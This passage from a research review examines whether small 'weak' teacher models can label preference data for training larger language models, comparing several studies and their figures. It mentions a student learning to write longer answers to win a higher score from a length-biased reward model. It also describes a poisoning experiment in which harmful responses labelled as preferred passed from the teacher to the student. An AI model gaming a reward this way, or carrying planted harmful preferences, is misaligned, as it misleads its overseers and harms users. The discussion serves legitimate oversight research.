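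SFT is the most likely reason. Bai and colleagues collected most of the responses in HH-RLHF from models with 52 billion parameters, and even the worse response in a pair is usually far better than what an untuned OPT-1.3B writes. On the disputed pairs, the teacher's choices average 5.17 in gold reward, against about 2.2 for the untuned student. Copying them would raise the student's score a lot, and DPO on pairs with almost no gap would then do little harm. Geng and colleagues also found that SFT helps when the responses come from a stronger model than the one being trained. With random reversal, the student copies worse responses, averaging about 4.2, and DPO then trains it strongly in the wrong direction, which fits its score of 1.53. Tao and Li give no score for a student trained with SFT alone, so the size of this effect is unknown. Without that score, the 4.01 is poor evidence that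 the labels on disputed pairs teach the student anything useful.

### Why weak labels might come out ahead

A plateau can explain why weak labels would match human labels, but not why they would do slightly better. If that small lead is real, it needs another cause, and Tao and Li's figures are evidence against the obvious ones. Human labels have the larger gap, and they also give the student slightly better responses to copy during SFT, with an average gold reward of 5.77 against 5.63 for the weak labels.

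One possible explanation is that training averages out the crowd workers' mistakes. Different workers' mistakes are unrelated, and a small model that sees each pair once per training stage can hardly memorize them, so it mostly learns patterns that hold across many workers. Bai and colleagues found something like this in their own data, where the largest reward model trained on the crowd workers' choices agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowd workers did. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) gives an example of how noisy a single judgement can be. In that study, 468 people rated 900 chatbot responses, with about five people rating each. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, one person's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32, while OpenAI's o3 model reached 0.58 against the human average. Since o3 worked from instructions and had not learned from those ratings,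 this is better evidence that individual judgements are noisy than that training removes the noise.

Tao and Li's control runs test this more directly. A student trained on the human labels that the teacher agreed with scored 4.78, while one trained on an equally large random sample of human labels scored 4.57. Both learned only from human choices, so the difference comes from which pairs they saw, and removing the pairs where the teacher disagreed seems to help. However, each score comes from a single run, and the difference is no larger than the uncertain lead it would explain. Yeh and colleagues also improved a model by cleaning HH-RLHF. They reversed the labels that all eight reward models disagreed with and removed pairs that probably had two bad responses. GPT-4o judged that a Llama-3-8B model trained on the cleaned data won or tied 77 of 100 comparisons with one trained on the original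 data. Cleaning with models trained on HH-RLHF itself, which is closer to what Tao and Li's teacher does, worked less well.

Averaging removes only the errors that people do not share. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that crowd workers miss factual errors, and miss more of them when an answer is worded assertively. A teacher trained on such workers' choices would also learn this bias.

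A less flattering explanation for the lead is that the teacher and the gold reward model may both favor longer answers. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* describes reward models that give too much weight to length and too little to factual accuracy. Tao and Li print four examples in which the gold reward model scored the teacher's choice above the crowd worker's, and in all four the teacher had chosen the longer response. In one of them, a user asks why body weight affects tolerance to alcohol. The teacher's choice cites unnamed studies to say that heavier people may tolerate less, which is roughly backwards. It scored 8.05, against 6.66 for a shorter answer that was also wrong. Four hand-picked examples prove little, and labelers do not always favor longer answers. Bansal and colleagues found no difference in average length between preferred and rejected responses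 in their data, whether people or GPT-3.5 chose between them.

The gold reward model scores the human-chosen responses higher on average, so any taste it shares with the teacher is too weak to give the teacher's choices the higher score. That shared taste could still raise the scores of students trained on the teacher's labels, because DPO can exaggerate a small, consistent difference. In a toy experiment by Geng and colleagues, a model that normally wrote about six bold headings per answer wrote 81 after being trained to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two. If the teacher's labels favor longer responses more consistently than the crowd workers' labels do, a student could learn to write much longer answers and get a higher gold reward for them.

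## What other researchers' experiments add

### The closest re-test

In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić reran Tao and Li's method and then tried to improve on it. They trained the teacher on 30% of the human labels, compared with half in Tao and Li's main runs, and used it to label the remaining pairs. OPT-125M was again the teacher for the OPT students. They also trained students from Qwen2.5, a newer family of open models, using a 500-million-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the teacher.

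They also used a different measure: the share of test prompts on which a reward model scored the finished student's answer higher than an answer from the same student after SFT alone. A share of 50% means that preference training made no difference on balance. The measure excludes anything a student gained during SFT. Each student's SFT also used the responses that its own labels favoured, so the two students in a comparison have different baselines, and a poor SFT stage makes the baseline easier to beat.

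| Data | Students (average of four sizes) | Human labels | Weak labels | Weak labels weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF dialogues | OPT | 59.9% | 61.2% | 64.8% |
| | Qwen2.5 | 67.3% | 68.1% | 73.1% |
| TL;DR summaries | OPT | 55.2% | 50.0% | 58.2% |
| | Qwen2.5 | 58.1% | 58.7% | 63.4% |

Before any weighting, weak labels roughly match human labels in three of the four rows. These rows average results from sixteen students, eight of which did better with weak labels and eight with human labels. In Tao and Li's paper, weak labels did better in all eleven main comparisons. The re-test supports the claim that weak labels perform about as well as human labels, but not that they perform better.

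The exception is OPT on TL;DR, where human labels gave better results than weak labels at all four sizes, and weak labels produced no net gain over SFT. Tao and Li used the same teacher, four students and reward model as judge, but found that weak labels did better than human labels in every case. The re-test gave the teacher fewer labels and ran preference training for five passes through the data instead of one. The measure may also matter, since Tao and Li's average scores include whatever the labels contributed during SFT.

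All of these results come from single runs, and the noise looks large. Afzali and colleagues give two figures for what appears to be the same OPT-1.3B student trained on human labels, 71.5% in one table and 64.4% in another. For Qwen2.5-7B the two figures are 71.1% and 61.8%. With differences that large, a one-point lead is not meaningful. Even the five-point deficit on TL;DR could easily be dismissed as noise if it appeared only once, but it recurs at every student size.

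Results on two further datasets also suggest that weak labels match or slightly beat the original ones. On questions from four Reddit forums, where readers' votes supply the preferences, Qwen2.5 students averaged 55.8% with weak labels and 53.9% with the original ones. The other dataset, UltraFeedback, has labels based on GPT-4's scores, so its "human" baseline comes from GPT-4. With labels from small teachers trained on 30% of the original labels, OPT-13B scored 63.4%, against 61.3% with the original labels, and Qwen2.5-14B scored 78.3%, against 78.1%.

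### Weighting labels by confidence

Tao and Li's procedure records which response won and throws away the margin. Afzali and colleagues put the margin back. If the teacher scores the chosen response higher than the rejected one by a lead $d$, they multiply that pair's training loss by

$$C = 2\,\big(\sigma(d) - 0.5\big)$$

which runs from 0, when the teacher sees no difference, to 1, when it is certain. A lead of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.10 and a lead of 2 gives 0.76, so the clearer pair counts almost eight times as much. This makes sense if the teacher's mistakes fall mostly on close pairs, as Tao and Li concluded.

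The last column of the table shows gains of 4 to 8 points over plain weak labels, but not all of that comes from weighting, because the weighted version also replaces the DPO teacher with an ordinary reward model. With the new teacher and no weighting, OPT-1.3B reached 65.9% on the dialogues and Qwen2.5-7B reached 63.2%. Weighting raised them to 69.9% and 75.2%. Training on only the 30% of pairs with the largest leads gave 67.7% and 71.3%, which also beat using all the pairs at full weight. This is decent evidence that confidence carries useful information.

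It is harder to say whether weighted weak labels beat human labels, because the answer depends on the human baseline. OPT-1.3B with weighted labels is 5.5 points ahead of the lower baseline and 1.6 points behind the higher one. The human labels in this comparison were also unweighted. A developer could weight human labels by the teacher's confidence just as easily, and that might improve their results too.

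The re-test supplies the baseline that Tao and Li left out, a student trained directly on the labelled set. Afzali and colleagues tried several sizes of that set, and the teacher with confidence weighting did better at every size. With 20% of the human labels it scored 70.3%, against 69.7% for a student trained on all of them. The 0.6-point difference is too small to matter, but matching that student with a fifth of the labels would be valuable. This is the best evidence so far that a small teacher can reduce the number of human labels needed, although it applies to the weighted version, not the method Tao and Li tested.

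The saving also seems to depend on where the pairs come from. In another experiment, a Qwen2.5-3B student wrote new pairs of responses during training, and the small teacher labelled them as they appeared. With or without weighting, the student beat its SFT version on only 55 to 56% of dialogue prompts and on fewer than half of the summaries. An off-the-shelf reward model of about the same size as the teacher raised those figures to 85% for dialogue and 67% for summaries, so small size was not the obstacle. Afzali and colleagues blame the mismatch between the student's fresh responses and the fixed dataset that the teacher had learned from. The mismatch matters because Tao and Li suggest collecting unlabelled pairs cheaply by having various language models answer the same prompt.

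### A teacher close to chance

When Afzali and colleagues rebuilt the original teacher with OPT-125M, its choices matched the human labels on 52.1% of HH-RLHF pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Tao and Li report 60.6%. The ordinary reward model, built from the same network, matched 63.8%.

Applying the earlier rough calculation for crowd workers' reliability to these figures, we estimate that the rebuilt teacher picks the better response about 54% of the time, Tao and Li's teacher about 71% and the reward model about 77%. Yet on dialogues, the re-test's OPT students did about as well with the rebuilt teacher's labels as with human labels.

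In Tao and Li's control runs, random reversals of the human labels lowered the student's gold reward by about 0.7, so gold reward does respond to bad labels, at least when the errors are random. The re-test's measure also fell when the researchers deliberately corrupted the teacher's training data, in an experiment described below. These results count against the reading that the measure barely registers label quality. If that reading were right, a tie between weak and human labels would be little evidence about the quality of either. Tao and Li's comparison of the two kinds of teacher does fit it, since the student's score hardly changed.

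A more mundane explanation is that 52.1% may not be the accuracy of the labels the students learned from. Where Tao and Li report this figure, they say the teacher ranks two responses by their raw probabilities. Their actual rule, given in an appendix, divides each response's probability by its probability under the SFT version. Raw probability is a poor guide to quality, so if they used it to test accuracy but not to label the data, there is no puzzle to explain.

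Differences in training could also have produced a worse teacher. The re-test's teacher made five passes over its data, compared with one for Tao and Li's, and the extra passes give a small model more opportunity to memorize individual pairs. The smaller labelled set is a less likely cause, because in a separate test of the reward-model teacher, cutting its share of the data from 50% to 30% lowered its agreement with human labels only from 62.2% to 61.9%.

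### Large teachers that work from instructions

Models judge the answers in both of these papers. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* is more convincing on this point because people judged its answers, with three raters assessing each of about 2,000 test cases. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google used three sizes of the company's PaLM 2 model. They trained students from the smallest, PaLM 2 XS, on labels from either people or the largest, PaLM 2 L. The large model worked from written instructions and had no training on the task.

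People preferred the student trained on AI labels to its SFT version 71% of the time for summaries and 63% for helpful dialogue. They preferred the student trained on human labels to its SFT version 73% and 64% of the time. When people compared the two students directly, they chose the AI-label student 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue, neither distinguishable from a tie. On prompts that tested harmlessness, raters judged 88% of the AI-label student's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the human-label student.

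Lee and colleagues also tried a labeller no larger than the student. PaLM 2 XS agreed with human labels on only 62.7% of summary pairs, close to OPT-125M's rate on dialogues, while PaLM 2 L agreed on 78.0%. Yet the student did almost as well with the small labeller. People preferred it to the SFT version 68% of the time, compared with 71% with the large labeller, and both figures were 59% after a correction for summary length. This is the closest thing to human-rated support for Tao and Li's claim that the teacher's size matters little.

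Label quality may still matter. In another test, a better prompt raised PaLM 2 L's agreement with human labels from 76.1% to 78.0%, and people preferred summaries from the student trained on the improved labels 59% of the time, or 55% after the length correction. Nobody has explained why a 2-point gain in agreement had a noticeable effect when a 15-point loss had hardly any. Lee and colleagues caution that the prompt test compared only two models.

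Tao and Li use a tiny trained labeller instead of a large prompted one such as PaLM 2 L. In their test, it produced a better student than a prompted GPT-4 did. Unlike PaLM 2 L, however, their labeller needs human-labelled data.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) combines human and AI labels. A large general-purpose model first labels every pair, and a reward model then learns from those labels. Where the trained reward model contradicts one of its own training labels, that label is probably wrong. The procedure automatically reverses the labels in the most extreme cases, sends the next group to people, retrains the reward model and repeats. On HH-RLHF and TL;DR, Xu and colleagues report reaching the accuracy of full human labelling with 6 to 7% of the human effort. Pooling the two kinds of label did not help in Lee and colleagues' experiments, so the choice of which pairs people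 see may be what matters. Confidence weighting also identifies doubtful pairs, but it makes the student learn less from them instead of sending them to people.

Xu and colleagues measure a label's accuracy by whether it matches the human preference, so a model that correctly disagrees with a labeller's mistake is marked wrong. They also report that students trained on their curated labels outperformed students trained on fully human-labelled data. If that result holds up, matching the human labels is not the best possible outcome, as Tao and Li's figures also suggest.

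### The dispute over weak-to-strong generalization

Researchers at OpenAI had reached a much gloomier conclusion about weak teachers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained small models from the GPT-4 family on correct labels, had them label new examples, and trained larger models on the result. They compared each student with a ceiling, the same large model trained on the correct labels, and computed the performance gap recovered:

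$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 61% and the ceiling is 70%, the student has recovered 10% of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A value of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reaches the ceiling despite training on weak labels.

On standard language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a teacher at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap. In reward modelling, where the student predicts which of two ChatGPT responses people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% and almost never more than 20%. Extra training on the responses themselves, combined with stopping when the student did best against the true labels, raised this to 30 or 40%. Burns and colleagues say this stopping rule was a form of cheating, because a real weak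 supervisor would not have the true labels.

Tao and Li write that their findings "challenge these conclusions". The performance gap recovered is above 1 in all eleven of their main comparisons if the teacher's own answers score lower than those of the student and its human-label counterpart, which is very likely given the teacher's size. The students outscore the human-label counterparts that are treated as their ceiling, so human labels are not the best available training signal by the gold reward model's standards. The comparisons don't establish how much better a student could do with excellent labels.

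The two results can both be true because the experiments measured different abilities. Burns and colleagues tested whether a student could predict human choices. Tao and Li tested whether a student could write good answers, and never had their students judge anything.

Tao and Li's explanation for the difference is that human preferences are noisy, which makes accuracy on them a questionable measure. Random noise in the test labels cannot explain a low ratio, however. If a share $e$ of the labels is reversed at random, a model with true accuracy $a$ appears to have accuracy

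$$e + (1-2e)\,a$$

Subtracting one model's accuracy from another's cancels the $e$, and taking the ratio of these differences cancels the factor $1-2e$. Noise therefore lowers the measured accuracy of all three models but does not change the performance gap recovered.

Habits that labellers share are a better candidate. The ceiling model was trained on labels from the same kind of people who labelled the test set, so predicting their quirks raises its accuracy just as predicting their sound judgements does. A student that learns about those people's choices only through a small teacher will miss many of the quirks, which lowers its accuracy without necessarily making its answers worse.

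Lee and colleagues also found that a less accurate reward model could train a student that wrote about as well. For helpful dialogue, the reward model trained on AI labels predicted held-out human choices 67.8% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the one trained on human labels, but people rated the two resulting students about equally. This is also consistent with delta learning, whose benefits level off as the gap in quality between responses grows. Tao and Li's result is therefore a reason not to use Burns and colleagues' 10% to predict how well a trained assistant will answer. It does not overturn the finding that weak labels are a poor way to teach a model to predict human judgements.

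### Supervising models beyond human ability

Burns and colleagues used small models as stand-ins for people supervising a future system, which might, for example, write a million lines of complicated code that nobody can reliably check. Tao and Li's experiment resembles that situation less than it first appears, because their teacher learned from tens of thousands of human choices about everyday conversations, which people can judge fairly well. If people cannot judge the work at all, no such labelled set exists, and they become the weak teacher themselves.

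Training also requires a source of good answers. Even Tao and Li's 13-billion-parameter student mostly copied text from a larger model, and the labels only had to help it choose which text to copy. Burns and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in the version of their experiment that trained students on the responses. A system more capable than any other would have no stronger model to copy.

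Burns and colleagues point out that a student with unlimited data, trained only to fit its teacher's labels, would reproduce the teacher, including its errors. They saw signs of this on the reward-modelling task, where students far larger than their teachers often improved at first and then lost accuracy well before they had seen all the data once. Larger students did copy fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones, which is encouraging. But human mistakes may be much easier for a model to imitate than OPT-125M's. Training on human writing gives a model many chances to learn how people think, including where they go wrong, and little reason to learn the errors of a small neural network.

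The corruption experiment in the re-test shows that systematic errors pass from teacher to student. Afzali and colleagues took a teacher meant to learn helpfulness and added training examples in which a harmful response was labeled "preferred". As the share of these examples rose from 5% to 20%, the student's result on harmlessness prompts fell from 70.1% to 62.2%. With confidence weighting, the result fell less, from 69.3% to 65.1%. Weighting could not prevent the fall because a teacher can be confident about errors it learned in training.

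Theoretical work is more hopeful, provided the student has already learned the relevant features in its earlier training. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) makes this assumption when it analyses students that learn a reward from a weaker model, so the weak labels only need to draw out what the student has already learned. The assumption is reasonable for Tao and Li's students, which were trained on a great deal of helpful human writing before they were given any preference labels, but it is much harder to check for a skill that no human has demonstrated.
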